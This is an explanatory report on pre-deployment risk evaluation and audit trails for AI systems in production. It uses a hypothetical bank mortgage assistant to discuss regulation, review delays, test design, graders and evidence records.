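# Automated risk evaluation before deployment and audit trails for AI systems in production

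## What has to be decided and recorded before an AI system goes live

Before an organisation releases or changes an AI system, someone has to decide whether the new version is safe enough. Months later, an auditor, a regulator or a customer's lawyer may ask how they decided. Automated risk evaluation informs the decision by using scripted tests to run the system on chosen inputs, score the outputs and save the results. An audit trail helps answer the later question with a time-ordered record of technical events and human decisions, kept in a form that lets readers detect later changes.

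Software teams have long run automatic tests on each change, and banks have long had someone other than the builder check the statistical models behind their lending. Both practices are harder to apply to language models, because the same question can get different answers on different days and customers can type anything. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) point out in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, a review of 44 studies, that a system's performance can also decline after release as the incoming data change, while the usual measures of processor and memory use look normal.

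A hypothetical bank has an assistant that answers 10,000 mortgage questions a day on its website and app. An error in one of every thousand answers would misinform ten customers a day. The mortgage team now wants the assistant to explain early repayment charges, the fees a borrower pays for paying off a fixed-rate loan early.

### The system is more than the model

The bank rents its language model from a supplier. In this release the model stays the same, but much of the system around it changes. The developers add a paragraph to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each customer's question. They add forty pages about repayment charges to the document store, where the assistant finds passages to base its answers on. They also propose a calculator that the model could call to work out the charge on a particular loan. For now, they don't change the filter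 that blocks certain answers before customers see them, or settings such as how much randomness is used in choosing words.

The model, prompt, documents, tools, filters and settings can each alter what a customer reads. An employee who replaces the fee schedule in the document store with next year's draft changes the assistant's answers without changing any code or the model's version number. A bank that tests only when its supplier ships a new model will miss this change. The bank has to approve the whole configuration, meaning one list with the exact version of every part.

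The parts around the model can matter more than the model itself. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, has a framework on banks' use of AI. It gives examiners the example of a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions, which could pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts (OCC, 2026). By that reasoning, the calculator deserves more attention than anything else in the proposal.

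### One release, from proposal to live use

At intake, the product owner in the mortgage team writes down what the assistant will do, what it will not do, which data it may read and when it must pass a customer to a person. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists much the same contents for a document that a bank may draw up before deployment and again after a material change. If this record is vague, a tester cannot later tell a wrong answer from an answer to an out-of-scope question.

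Risk and legal staff then classify the proposed use. They ask how much harm a wrong answer could do, whether the bank could undo it, and how much the system does without a person. The calculator carries more risk than general explanations because it would have to read customers' balances, and a borrower might sell a house based on its figure. For general explanations, the assistant can send the borrower to the bank for a written quotation. So the risk staff let the explanations go forward, ask for a separate proposal for the calculator, and name the risks they want kept within limits, such as the assistant misstating a charge.

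Each named risk needs a control, which is a check that the system must pass or a procedure that people must follow to keep the risk within limits. For example, a procedure might require a lawyer to read every new document before it enters the store. A control written exactly enough for a program to return pass or fail is an acceptance criterion. For the misstated charges, the staff require answers to agree with the fee schedule on at least 392 of 400 English test questions and at least 98 of 100 Spanish ones. They have to set these thresholds by judging what the bank can tolerate, because testing cannot determine them.

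Now the developers run the automated evaluation, a scripted test that puts the questions to the assistant, scores the outputs and saves the result. The grader that scores the outputs may be a program that compares figures, a second language model or a person. Suppose the assistant gets 395 of the 400 English questions right and 96 of the Spanish ones. The developers store each result as an evidence record, which links the result of one control to the exact versions of the system, data and test that produced it. They can do this, for example, by saving a hash of each file, a short fingerprint computed from the content that changes if the content changes. Without some such link, nobody can show that the scores belong to the version of the assistant that customers are using.

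Someone other than the developers then reviews the evidence. Bank supervisors call this "effective challenge", and the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines it demandingly. The challengers need the expertise to criticise the work, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get something changed. Banks are most likely to neglect the last condition, because a reviewer whom everyone ignores causes no expense or delay. In the invented case, the reviewer reads the four failed Spanish answers and traces them all to one mistranslated sentence in the new documents. The translators need a week to correct and recheck the text.

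The proposal has reached the release gate, the step that allows or holds a release according to the evidence. The gate holds it because the Spanish criterion is unmet. The approver, a senior manager who is accountable for the assistant, can wait for the translators or sign a waiver, which is a recorded decision to release despite an unmet control, with an owner, a reason and limits. The approver signs a waiver under which Spanish questions about repayment charges will go to staff for at most fourteen days, and the head of the mortgage team owns the exception. Switching on that routing changes the system's settings, so the developers test it before anything goes live.

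There is precedent for releasing a system under a waiver with limits. In their guidance for traditional statistical models, the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies say that validation, the check that a model performs as expected, generally comes before first use. They accept that a model may sometimes be used first when the business need is urgent. The bank should then explain the model's limitations to the people involved and consider controls such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

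Rollout starts with 5% of customers, or about 500 questions a day. If 6% of questions concern repayment charges, the assistant gives about 30 answers a day on this new subject, or about 210 in the first week. A fault that affects one such answer in a thousand has roughly an 81% chance of not appearing in that week, so a week without faults is good evidence that there are no common faults but little evidence that there are no rare ones.

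Operations staff take over once the assistant serves everyone. They watch the system and have the authority and practical ability to step in, which the OCC calls human-on-the-loop. A human-in-the-loop arrangement would require them to approve 10,000 answers a day before customers read them, which they cannot do. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework covers monitoring of both average performance and infrequent events that could cause material harm. For the bank, that means tracking the share of correct answers and reading individual complaints. When the staff find a new kind of error, they can restore the previous configuration, and the developers can add the question that triggered it to the next evaluation.

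Throughout this process, people and software add to the audit trail: the proposal, the classification and its reasons, the file versions, the evidence records, the gate's result, the waiver, and the hour the rollout began. Internal auditors work from this trail. In an audit, someone who did not produce the evidence examines it against stated criteria. Internal audit's role is generally to judge whether the bank's practices are rigorous and effective and whether staff follow the policies, and the Federal Reserve does not expect it to repeat the developers' or validators' work. An auditor looking at this release might use the waiver to check that Spanish questions went to staff and that the exception ended on time. A regulator's examiner may later ask to see the same material and the auditor's findings.

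Each piece depends on earlier ones, and the dependence is easy to break. If the risk staff never set a threshold, the evaluation produces a score with nothing to compare it to. If the approver agrees to the waiver in a chat message that nobody saves, the auditor sees a failed test followed by a release. Nirujan and colleagues found that existing mechanisms mostly detect, document or govern isolated parts of this process and rarely connect them. Many of the 44 studies they reviewed propose an architecture or a prototype, and fewer evaluate one in realistic production, so the review is a better guide to what researchers are building than to what companies do. The reviewers started from 2,590 database records and agreed only modestly better than chance about which full texts qualified (a kappa score of 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement). They resolved the conflicts by discussion.

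### The rules behind the practice

The main legal pressure in the European Union comes from the AI Act of 2024, which sets its heaviest duties, including risk management, logging and human oversight, for systems it classes as high-risk. EU law distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or places it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. A bank that builds its own assistant on a supplier's model can be both.

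Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the AI Act's high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, for stand-alone systems in the fields listed in Annex III. They start on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law already covers. The legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The European Commission had proposed tying the new start date to its own confirmation that standards were ready, but Parliament and Council insisted on fixed dates, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Duties already in force continue, and the Act's transparency duties have generally applied since 2 August 2026, according to Steptoe's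 *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

The mortgage assistant could count as high-risk under Annex III, which covers access to essential services and names systems that assess a person's creditworthiness. An assistant that explains repayment charges doesn't do this, but one that tells customers whether they would qualify for a loan comes much closer. Developers could make that change with a few lines in the prompt, which is a good reason to record the classification again for each release, along with the facts it is based on.

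High-risk systems already in use before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly after it, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A bank that relies on this exemption will therefore want records showing what it has and hasn't changed since then.

American supervisors rely more on guidance. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued the revised model risk guidance, numbered SR 26-2 by the Federal Reserve. It replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on which banks had built their model checks. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and say that non-compliance will not bring supervisory criticism. In a footnote, they exclude generative AI (systems that produce content) and agentic AI (systems that take actions)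 as "novel and rapidly evolving". The mortgage assistant is generative, so it is not covered by the document that a bank's model-risk staff probably know best. Under the same footnote, the bank remains responsible for determining appropriate governance and controls for whatever the guidance omits.

In its accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC announced that the agencies planned a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. On 4 November 2026 the OCC, acting alone, published the examiners' framework and announced it in the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following an executive order, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence in general, including ordinary chatbots. The framework groups sixteen components under six headings. The "assurance" heading, which concerns evidence that controls continue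 to work, covers testing, documentation, suppliers and internal audit.

Morrison Foerster stress that this framework does not bind banks either, but banks cannot safely ignore it, because examiners are already asking about AI. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that regulators had begun to raise AI in routine examinations. In September, the umbrella group of the state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, published the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). Expectations about suppliers, which matter to any bank that rents its model, are still changing. In November, the federal agencies gave the public more time to comment on proposed guidance (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk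 management guidance*, 2026).

Two voluntary frameworks give organisations in any industry a structure to work from. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 and organised it around four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits an organisation uses to run its AI work. An outside body can certify that an organisation meets these requirements. Both frameworks leave each organisation to decide what error rate is acceptable.

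## Why manual review steps are slow

A review can take months even though nobody works on it for more than a few days. Part of that time is spent waiting for a committee to meet or a reviewer to become free. The developers also have to collect evidence, and redo some of it when a reviewer sends the proposal back with questions. Then somebody has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. These delays have different causes, so fixing one may not shorten the others. For example, if the committee doesn't meet for another three weeks, the proposal has to wait even if software gathers the evidence in an hour.

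### A committee for every proposal

One global financial services firm ran into most of these delays at once. Van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet interviewed seventeen of its leaders in 2025 for *Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI*, a briefing that MIT's Center for Information Systems Research published in March 2026. The briefing calls the firm FinCo to protect its identity.

When generative AI emerged in late 2022, FinCo's employees began using unapproved tools to draft client messages and summarise reports. Executives worried about data breaches and moved quickly to set up formal controls. The board asked for a comprehensive AI policy, which took close to a year, involved hundreds of people and was out of date by the time it was finished. FinCo also created regional AI Review Committees, which considered low- and medium-risk proposals once a month, and a corporate committee, which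 considered high-risk ones once a quarter.

A low-risk AI agent prototype that involved no sensitive data took six months to get approved. FinCo had built FinGPT, an internal tool for safe experiments that blocked outbound internet traffic, logged conversations and masked personal details. Employees still needed sign-off from both the legal team and a review committee before they could use it. Outside the committees, the risk, compliance, legal, procurement and architecture teams each applied their own criteria, and nobody coordinated them.

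Frustrated teams went back to unapproved tools. Vendors pitched directly to business leaders who were making no progress through official channels. Unauthorised use spread more widely than before, and the board ordered an urgent redesign. The slow process had probably reduced FinCo's oversight, since the firm could log what staff typed into FinGPT but not what they typed into outside tools.

### How the waiting adds up

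The researchers don't break down the prototype's six months, but waiting for committee meetings can cause such a delay. Suppose the mortgage bank has a committee that meets once a month. A proposal that is ready on a random day waits half a month on average. If the committee sends it back with a question, the developers may answer within a day but still have to wait for the next meeting, so each return adds a month. With two returns, the average wait is two and a half months. For a quarterly committee, the first wait averages a month and a half, and each return adds three months.

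A monthly committee would have had to send FinCo's prototype back five or six times for returns alone to take up six months. That seems like a lot for a low-risk proposal. Van der Meulen and colleagues also attribute the delay to committees that couldn't keep up with the number of proposals and a queue in which low-risk requests moved no faster than high-stakes ones.

*Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?* describes research ethics panels at the Faculty of Tropical Medicine of Mahidol University in Thailand, each of which met once a month for about three hours. Researchers whose studies needed a full meeting waited about 30 days from submission to the first reply. Waiting for the next monthly meeting would account for roughly half of that time.

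A reviewer who takes proposals as they arrive has no meeting to wait for, but a queue can still form. Let *s* be the average working time for one review and *u* the share of time the reviewer is busy. If proposals arrive at random and reviews vary widely in length (strictly, if their lengths follow an exponential distribution), the average time from arrival to completion is

T = s / (1 − u)

To see why, suppose a new proposal finds L others in the system on average, including the one under review. Each takes *s* to finish, as does the new one, so T = s(L + 1). By Little's law, L also equals the arrival rate times T. The arrival rate is u/s, so L = uT/s. Substituting gives T = uT + s, which rearranges to T = s/(1 − u).

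A review that requires an average of two days' work takes an average of 10 working days to come back when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, and 40 when the reviewer is busy 95% of the time. In the busier case, the proposal spends 38 of the 40 days waiting. A manager who fills three-quarters of a reviewer's one free day in five therefore quadruples the turnaround time. Variation in the length of reviews also adds to the wait. If every review took exactly two days, the averages would fall to 6 and 21 days, so standard submissions can help even if they don't shorten the average review. Real reviewers reorder their work and stay late, so these figures are better for comparing arrangements than for predicting when a review will finish.

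Now suppose that half of each two-day review goes on finding test results and matching them to the right version of the assistant. Automated evaluation and evidence records could remove that half. The effect depends on what else changes:

| Situation | Review time | Reviewer busy | Average time to completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual review | 2 days | 95% | 40 days |
| Automation halves the review, same number of proposals | 1 day | 47.5% | 1.9 days |
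| Automation halves the review, twice as many proposals | 1 day | 95% | 20 days |
| Automation helps only the developers, who submit 3% more proposals | 2 days | 97.9% | 93 days |

Halving the review time has such a large effect because it also halves the share of time the reviewer is busy. Much of the gain disappears if developers respond by proposing more changes. If automation speeds up the developers' work but not the reviewer's, the queue gets longer.

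Automation doesn't change how often a committee meets. It can reduce returns caused by a missing result or a score from the wrong version, but not those made because the committee thinks the developers have set the threshold too low. In the bank's release, a program could flag the failed Spanish answers in minutes, but the translators would still need a week, and setting the threshold would still take human judgement.

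### What companies and hospitals report

Company surveys report long waits but don't show what caused them. *How Does Your AI Governance Strategy Stack Up?* presents a 2025 survey of 100 senior AI and data leaders by ModelOp, which sells AI governance software. In the survey, 56% said a generative AI project takes 6 to 18 months to get from intake to production, and 44% called the governance process too slow. The 6 to 18 months include building the system, so they give little indication of how long reviewers took.

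*AI's Time-to-Market Quagmire*, by ModelOp's chief executive, Foley (2025), reports that 55% of the companies surveyed rely on manual methods such as spreadsheets and email to manage intake. *New Data Shows Why AI Governance Must Start Before You Build Anything*, by ModelOp's survey partner, Corinium, gives 36%, so the share is uncertain even within this one survey. Deloitte found that 24% of banks in Europe, the Middle East and Africa still relied on Excel to manage model risk in 2025.

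ModelOp surveyed another 100 AI leaders for 2026. According to ModelOp's *Can You Scale AI Without Losing Control (or ROI)?*, 60% of projects using AI agents reached production within three months, while higher-risk ones typically took 6 to 12 months. Closer review may explain some of the difference, but riskier systems are probably also harder to build.

A larger survey also leaves the cause unclear. *AI and governance issues*, in the Journal of Accountancy, reports that Grant Thornton asked nearly 1,000 business leaders to name up to three organisational reasons why AI underperforms, and 46% chose governance or compliance barriers. Respondents could have chosen that answer because their company's reviews take too long or because it hardly reviews AI at all. Grant Thornton leans towards the second explanation, but it sells audit and advisory services and so has a commercial interest in that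 reading.

Vijjhalwar, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from a multi-centre implementation of an artificial intelligence algorithm*, followed five hospitals in Britain's National Health Service that planned to install the same AI tool for detecting spinal fractures on CT scans. Information governance staff, who check how a hospital handles patient data, took between 5 and 13 months to approve it. Four hospitals then needed another 7 to 13 months before the tool analysed its first scan, and the fifth withdrew.

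The delays seem to have come more from unresolved questions and thin staffing than from paperwork. The hospital that required the most documents, nine, was the quickest to sign off. The hospital that withdrew required no more than four, but its staff spent twelve months corresponding about where clinical care ended and research began, then raised new questions about indemnity and procurement. Each hospital had a single governance contact, often with no cover for holidays or sickness. IT staff took four months at one hospital and six at another to answer the first setup request, although funding was already in place. An automated test of the tool's accuracy would have shortened few of these delays.

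The researchers reconstructed this history from emails and meeting records, and nobody had logged how long staff worked on each form. The study is therefore good evidence of waiting and rework, but not of how much time staff spent on judgement. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the tool.

A larger NHS programme also ran late. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) examines how regional networks bought AI for chest scans in a programme covering 66 hospital trusts. Contracts were expected by November 2023, but the three networks studied most closely signed theirs between March and September 2024. Local governance varied, but staff were also overworked and losing bidders challenged decisions. Some members of the buying panels received so much technical documentation that they struggled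 to make an informed choice. A bank that attaches every test log to a proposal could slow its reviews in the same way.

### A government programme that became faster

The United States government's FedRAMP programme checks the security of cloud services for federal agencies. It publishes enough figures to compare automation with other ways of clearing a review backlog, though it doesn't test whether a chatbot answers correctly.

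In the autumn of 2024, nearly 90 services were waiting for FedRAMP authorisation, and FedRAMP planned to complete 50 in the year. At that pace, the last in line would wait about 1.8 years. In its account of the year to September, FedRAMP (2025) acknowledged that final authorisation had been taking more than a year and at times nearly two. By then it had cut the final review to under 30 days.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which houses FedRAMP, gave automation much of the credit for the fall in review times to about five weeks. GSA (2025) attributed the fall to an effort that included FedRAMP 20x, a new route on which companies submit automated security checks instead of long written descriptions. But according to FedRAMP, the fall came on the older route, after managers moved nearly all the staff to the backlog and the programme's board narrowed the final review. Reviewers then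 made sure agencies had the information to weigh the risks, instead of trying to eliminate every risk themselves. Over the year, FedRAMP authorised 131 services by the older route and 13 by 20x.

The queue figures fit this explanation. FedRAMP (2025) reported in July that it had authorised more than 100 services in six months and that fewer than 15 were typically waiting for review. By Little's law, that implies an average wait of just under four weeks.

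Human review was still the bottleneck on the 20x route. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* records 26 complete submissions between 30 May and 18 August 2025, of which reviewers had finished 13 by the end of September. Some submissions were excellent and others "terribly confusing". After a second pilot, FedRAMP (2026) listed practices that had made reviews much faster, including files in a consistent machine-readable format, a short explanation of what each piece of evidence was for, and a clear definition of when a check fails. Each of these saves the reviewer time, and by the queue formula, that shortens waits most when the reviewer is busy.

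The full process opened in the summer of 2026. By 3 November, seven products held its entry-level certificate and one, from the AI company Perplexity, held the certificate closest to the old "moderate" level (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*). Nearly 100 more had started the process. FedRAMP took more than 17 months from announcing 20x to issuing the first certificate, but it spent that time on pilots and rules as well as reviews. It is too early to tell how the new process will handle a queue of nearly 100.

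### What a slower review can buy

Some delay is useful. A reviewer with enough time can look into the reasons for a score, as the bank's reviewer did with the Spanish answers. A limited release also needs time, which faster software can't reduce. The bank would have to keep its 5% rollout going for about 100 days to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in one of every thousand repayment answers.

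FedRAMP's critics think it has given up too much scrutiny for speed. Former staff and contractors told ProPublica that the programme, with roughly two dozen employees and its smallest budget in a decade, is now little more than a rubber stamp for industry. The General Services Administration replied that oversight is stronger than before. Settling the dispute would require comparing later security failures in services that FedRAMP approved quickly with those in services it approved slowly. A similar comparison would be useful for AI systems, since shorter testing could miss faults that emerge only after long probing.

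But the same investigation describes a long review that produced little scrutiny. In 2020, FedRAMP's reviewers asked Microsoft for diagrams showing how its GCC High service encrypted data as it travelled between servers. For years Microsoft sent answers the reviewers considered incomplete. Microsoft told ProPublica that it had provided comprehensive documentation, and one of its officials blamed the lack of any standard for the diagrams. Agencies could use the service during the review, and it spread across the government.

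In late 2024 FedRAMP authorised GCC High, largely because so many agencies already depended on it. FedRAMP's reviewers had just reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". After nearly five years, they still lacked the evidence they wanted and had no practical way to refuse. An agreed format for the diagrams and a set date for rejecting the application would probably have given them more control than the extra years.

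### Remedies that need no software

Organisations can shorten many of these waits by changing who has to approve what. Van der Meulen and colleagues describe another highly regulated organisation that sorted its AI projects into three risk tiers. High-risk projects went to the full committee, middle-tier projects could go ahead on platforms with controls already in place, and low-risk teams could proceed on their own with approved tools. Staff assigned the tiers from short intake forms without holding a meeting, and later checked whether the projects' risk had grown.

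FinCo had rated its proposals by risk too, but it used the rating only to decide which committee would see them. Risk tiers save the most time when they let some proposals skip the committee. If a reviewer is busy 95% of the time, removing half the proposals from the queue cuts the average turnaround for the rest from 40 days to 3.8, assuming the removed proposals would have taken as long to review as the others. That saves nearly as much time as halving the review time through automation, and it requires only a rule and people who apply it sensibly.

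With pre-approved patterns, reviewers approve a type of change once, and teams can then repeat it without a new review. The mortgage bank might let its staff update branch opening hours in the document store this way. Under delegated sign-off, the head of the mortgage team could approve somewhat larger changes within written limits. Both methods depend on someone noticing when a change falls outside the limits, and a new fee schedule can look like a routine document update. Automated tests help here because the bank can run the relevant ones on every routine change without sending it to a reviewer.

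None of this prevents rework if the risk staff see a proposal only when it is finished. Another financial firm in the MIT briefing put a risk officer in its data platform team from the first day, and the team later passed a full audit with no findings.

Evidence from clinical trials suggests that sorting applications by risk speeds up approval but may not lead to a much earlier launch. *Factors influencing the time to ethics and governance approvals for clinical trials* (Crosby, Malavisi and colleagues, 2023) examined 150 cases of a hospital or clinic preparing to join a trial. Governance approval came faster where reviewers sorted applications by risk, even after the researchers adjusted for other differences. Yet the median time to get a site running was 236 days with sorting and 224 without it, a difference the researchers could not distinguish from chance. Ethics and governance approvals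 took up only about a third of the total time. Most of the sites were in Australia, and the researchers had to exclude 95% of the available records because of missing information.

The bank should therefore find out what slows its own reviews before choosing a remedy. If its audit trail records when each proposal arrives, when a reviewer opens it or sends it back with questions, and when someone decides, the bank can measure most of the waiting and rework directly.

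## How a risk becomes an automated test

A program can test for a risk only after someone has turned a general worry into a question with a yes-or-no answer. But according to the AI centre at NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, evaluators of AI systems often don't state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement was valid.

The centre has drafted guidance, NIST AI 800-2, on testing language models with automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft's three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. On 5 December, NIST's list of AI news had no notice of a final version, so the January draft is probably still the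 latest, although a missing notice is weak evidence.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* builds on that draft. The network, which links government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, completed the document in July, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). *Best Practice* is written for outside evaluators who run existing tests of how well a model performs a task. It doesn't cover tests of how likely a system is to behave in a certain way, or explain how to build new tests. The mortgage bank needs both, so its staff can use the advice on objectives, settings and records but will need other sources for the rest.

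A second NIST draft, AI 200-2, which opened for comment in August (NIST, 2026), comes closer to what they need. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026), organisations following the draft start from their own objectives and build a set of test events around them, instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests.

### From a worry to a criterion

The bank's risk staff have listed "unsuitable product advice" as a risk for the assistant. Two testers could disagree about whether the same answer fits that description, so the staff first write down how a customer would come to harm. In their example, a borrower tells the assistant they will probably move next year and asks whether to fix the rate for five years. The assistant recommends it. The borrower moves after fourteen months and owes an early repayment charge of 3% of the balance.

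Next the staff state a requirement that the assistant must not recommend a particular product to an individual customer, and must offer an appointment with an adviser to anyone who asks for a recommendation. This rule is simpler than letting the assistant give advice and requiring the advice to be suitable. To test for suitability, a tester would need each customer's income, debts and plans, and a qualified adviser's opinion of every answer. The bank wants the assistant only for general explanations anyway.

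This rule is easier to test than the harm, but it misses some of the harm. An assistant can steer a borrower towards a five-year fix without recommending it, by praising steady payments and leaving out the early repayment charge. The network warns that once evaluators decide to automate the grading, they tend to favour what a machine can score easily over what they wanted to know. The staff therefore add a second requirement, that any comparison of fixed terms must mention early repayment charges.

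To make the first requirement measurable, the staff define a recommendation as a statement that a named product or fixed term is the better choice for this customer. Under this definition, "A two-year fix ends sooner, so you could move after that without a charge" passes, while "With a move coming up, go for the two-year fix" fails, even though it may be sensible advice. The assistant may fail on at most 3 of 300 questions that invite a recommendation, and at least 98 of 100 comparisons must mention the charge. An assistant that refused to discuss mortgages would never recommend anything, so the staff also require useful answers to at least 95 of 100 ordinary questions.

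### Questions and settings

The staff collect questions from old chat logs, with personal details removed, and ask advisers for cases where bad advice would do the most harm. They rewrite both in different tones and add conversations in which a customer asks for a recommendation three times in a row. The network recommends testing under conditions close to actual use, and few customers write a single, clearly worded question.

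The staff end up with 1,200 questions that invite a recommendation. They withhold 300 for the final test and give the developers the other 900 to use while adjusting the prompt. This fits the network's rule of thumb of reserving 20–30% of the items for the final run. If the developers adjusted the prompt until all 300 questions passed, they would learn little about how the system handles the next customer's question. The test also becomes less informative, though more slowly, when people read the failures and fix them. After the translators correct the sentence behind the four failed Spanish answers, the retest therefore needs some new Spanish questions too.

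The developers run the whole assistant with the filter on, as it would be for customers. They record the exact version of every part and the settings that the network lists, including how random the model's word choice is, how much effort it spends on reasoning, and which company runs it. Two companies can serve the same model with different capabilities, for instance because one has compressed it to save money. Answers also vary between runs even with the randomness set to zero, for reasons such as how the supplier groups requests.

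The bank therefore asks each question five times, which yields 1,500 answers. It fails a question if any of the five answers contains a recommendation, because one bad answer is enough to hurt a customer. This is stricter than scoring each answer separately. If each answer has an independent 2% chance of containing a recommendation, 98% of answers are clean, but the chance that all five answers to a question are clean is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. Under the bank's rule, a limit of 3 failed questions in 300 corresponds to roughly one bad answer in 500. The staff write the rule into the criterion before the run, when nobody yet knows which rule would give the assistant a better score.

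### Who or what grades the answers

An exact-match grader compares the output with a stored answer. It works when a correct output can take only one form. For example, if the assistant attaches the label "adviser" whenever it passes a customer to a person, the grader can check for that label. But it would mark "3 per cent" wrong if the stored answer were "3%".

A rule-based grader checks responses using patterns or calculations. To find recommendations, it might search for a product name within a few words of "recommend", "best" or "go for". It is fast and always gives the same result for the same text. But it would wrongly flag "I can't recommend the five-year fix" and miss "most people in your position take the two-year deal".

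A model-based grader is a second language model that scores outputs using written instructions, called a rubric. It can usually detect a recommendation phrased in unfamiliar words. But its scores can change between runs and between versions of the grading model, so the version and the rubric belong in the evidence record. The network recommends checking the grader against human judgements on a representative sample, and suggests combining several graders or rubrics.

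Human graders can judge meaning and context, and the bank would use mortgage advisers for this. At a minute per answer, grading 1,500 answers would take 25 hours for every release, and two advisers might still disagree about a borderline case.

The bank can use an exact-match grader to check the handovers, a rule-based grader to look for the repayment charge, and a model to look for recommendations. Advisers then read every answer the model flagged and 150 random answers it passed. If they read only the flagged answers, they would catch the model's false alarms but not the recommendations it missed, and those misses make the assistant look safer than it is.

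### What the harness saves

Most teams use an existing evaluation harness, which is software that sends the questions, handles errors, passes the answers to the grader and logs the results. Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, is one example. An Inspect log contains the task, the model's name, the settings and the version of the evaluation code, as well as the input, output and score for every question.

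The network advises evaluators to keep these full logs as well as the averages, and to log the work of any model-based grader. It also recommends labelling each run as a trial or the final test. Without labels, a team could run the final test repeatedly and present the best result. A weak version with a 30% chance of passing any one attempt has an 88% chance of passing at least once in six.

A harness logs only what passes through it. If the developers test the assistant through the same web page that customers use, the log will contain the questions and answers but not the version of the document store or the filter. The developers have to add the hashes of those files themselves.

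The network advises evaluators to report the uncertainty around each score, the method used to combine repeated answers, and the settings they tried and dropped. It also considers it best practice to write down and approve the plan before testing starts.

### Forty-three tests for one law

The bank's criteria cover one risk. In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tried to cover Articles 8 to 15 of the EU's AI Act, which contain the technical duties for high-risk systems, with 43 acceptance criteria in six modules. A program checks the criteria at three points in the automated pipeline that builds, tests and releases software, and stores each result under the article it concerns.

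| Module | Criteria | Examples of what the program checks | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data lineage | 7 | Sources of training data, versions of the documents the system searches | Before release |
| Risk registry | 8 | Whether a changed prompt or document set led to a new assessment | Before release |
| Robustness testing | 9 | How often the system resists attacks | At the release gate |
| Output monitoring | 5 | Whether answers vary with the user's demographics | At the release gate |
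| Oversight hooks | 7 | Whether people approve, review or sample the system's actions | In use |
| Audit logging | 7 | Whether logs are complete, tamper-evident and searchable by article | In use |

The data module divides documentation duties between supplier and bank as the law does. A bank that rents a model doesn't normally have to document the supplier's training data, so the module checks that the supplier has published the summary the Act requires. It then looks for the bank's own records on the parts the bank controls, such as its document store.

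Article 15 requires "appropriate levels" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, without giving a number. For robustness, Paul and Nandy calculate the minimum pass rate as

T = max(F, B − d)

where B is the level the provider claimed in its technical documentation, d is the largest loss it has declared tolerable, and F is a floor taken from the state of the art, such as a published benchmark. Suppose the bank claims that its assistant resists 97% of attacks, tolerates a loss of two percentage points and uses a floor of 90%. The assistant must then resist 95%. If the bank had claimed only 91%, the subtraction would give 89%, so the floor of 90% would apply.

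A provider that claims less therefore faces a lower threshold. The threshold can also fall over time. If the bank revises its claim after each release to match the latest measurement, 97% can become 95%, then 93%, without any release failing. Only the floor prevents this, and a general benchmark may be a poor measure of how well a mortgage assistant resists attempts to trick it into giving advice. Paul and Nandy's safeguard is to store all three inputs with their sources so that an assessor can dispute them.

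Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for "possible biases". In generated text, bias can lie in tone or emphasis, which no single label captures. Paul and Nandy replace it with eight measures that a program can compute for each answer:

| Measure | How the program computes it |
|---|---|
| Recommendation valence | How positive or negative the advice sounds, from −1 to 1 |
| Risk framing | Ratio of words about caution to words about opportunity |
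| Hedging | Rate of words such as "may" and "perhaps" |
| Recommendation strength | Number of direct instructions |
| Register | School grade needed to read the text |
| Claim density | Assertions per 100 tokens (words or parts of words) |
| Qualification | Frequency of disclaimers and refusals |
| Numerical detail | Number of explicit figures |

The program sends the same request many times and varies one detail about the customer, such as age band, income, region or implied gender. It then tests whether any of the eight measures differs between groups by more than chance would explain. An unbiased system would have about a one-in-three chance of failing at least one of eight independent tests at the usual 5% level. Paul and Nandy therefore apply Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test.

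The assistant passes if the program finds no significant difference, so a test with fewer questions is easier to pass. A failure can also be harmless. For example, an assistant probably should sound more cautious about a 25-year loan when the customer is 62 than when the customer is 30, so someone still has to read the answers.

### Two systems and twelve findings

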